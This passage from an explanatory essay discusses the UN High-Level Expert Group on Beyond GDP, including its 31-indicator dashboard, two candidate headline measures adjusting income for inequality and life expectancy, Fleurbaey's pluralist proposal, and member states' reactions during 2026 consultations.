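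The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP also warns that some violations, such as forced disappearances, torture, extrajudicial killings and crimes against humanity, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics". It wants governments to add qualitative monitoring, formal commitments and strong institutions for these violations. One practical reason for caution is that a government that tortures people will try to hide the number. A moral reason is that a fall from fifty victims to ten would look like good progress on a chart, although each of the ten has suffered a grave wrong. The warning applies to a dashboard as much as to an index, and it supports Nussbaum's view that a measure can rank two situations correctly and still leave out the wrong done in both.

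The group admits that the dashboard's main weakness is that when one indicator improves while another gets worse, or when they improve at different speeds, nobody can clearly tell from it whether the country is better off overall. If each of the 31 indicators were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, they would all move in the same direction about once in a billion times. In practice many of them rise together, but it is not unusual for a country's incomes to grow while its air gets worse.

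The experts therefore wanted one or more headline numbers to publish beside GDP, but after long discussions they could not agree on any. They describe two possibilities instead.

The first adjusts household income for inequality. The group leaves the inequality measure open, but a simple version could use the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. Suppose the typical country has a Gini of 0.36, and we multiply each country's income by (1 − its Gini)/(1 − 0.36). A country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.28 then has an adjusted income of $22,500. A richer but less equal country, with $22,000 and a Gini of 0.44, has an adjusted income of only $19,250. Most countries already have the data for this, but the result leaves out health, safety and everything else that isn't income.

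The second starts from the same adjusted income and lowers it further when a country falls short of a benchmark on health, environmental quality or other goods. Someone must decide how much income each shortfall is worth. Fleurbaey, who advised the group, gives a formula for this adjustment. If each missing year of life counts as much as losing about 5% of income, a country with $22,500 that is four years below the benchmark has its income lowered to 22,500 × e^(−0.2), or about $18,400. The group thinks researchers have reasonable estimates of this rate for life expectancy, but not yet for several other goods.

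Under the second option, readers could see which shortfall lowered the figure, and by how much. But Nussbaum's objection still applies, because the country could offset the four missing years by becoming 22% richer. The first option has the same problem on a smaller scale, since enough extra income would offset any increase in inequality short of the maximum.

Fleurbaey had argued in January that a pluralist society can't settle on one indicator, because people disagree about what makes one person better off than another and about how much priority the worse-off should get. He recommends a separate headline number, with its own dashboard, for each of the egalitarian, libertarian, meritocratic and utilitarian schools of thought. One libertarian measure divides a person's income after taxes and benefits by her market income. Someone who earns $100,000 and keeps $60,000 scores 0.6, while someone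 who earns $10,000 and has $12,000 after benefits scores 1.2, so the richer person counts as worse off. A utilitarian might average people's life satisfaction.

Fleurbaey's proposal is fairer to people who disagree about justice, and it makes each set of values easier to inspect. It also reduces indecision but doesn't remove it. If the headline numbers were independent, one of two policies would score higher on all four 1 time in 8, compared with 1 in 512 for ten numbers. Capability theorists may like the proposal less, because Fleurbaey objects to building the whole system on capabilities when they represent only one of the four schools.

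Opinion outside the group is similarly split. Bizikova and Adhikari, who reviewed articles about the report, found wide agreement that GDP is not enough. Some writers thought that only another single number could compete with it, while others feared that such a number would defeat the purpose. Several doubted that governments could set priorities with 31 indicators.

Member states have been welcoming but cautious. At the first consultation, the African Group asked for help with data and statistics. Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised against renegotiating individual indicators in the General Assembly and wanted the UN Statistical Commission to refine them. A group of middle-income countries wanted the indicators to affect who gets cheap loans, but Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not see that as the indicators' main purpose.

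According to a United Nations (2026) log of the process, governments and other organisations then sent in more than 160 submissions over the summer. A paper circulated to member states on 4 September reported that views were still divided, with some wanting no headline number, some a few and some a single composite index. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, while the United Kingdom tracks 59 well-being indicators of its own. In November, Spain and Malaysia, which are leading the talks, published a plan for further consultations, followed by negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.
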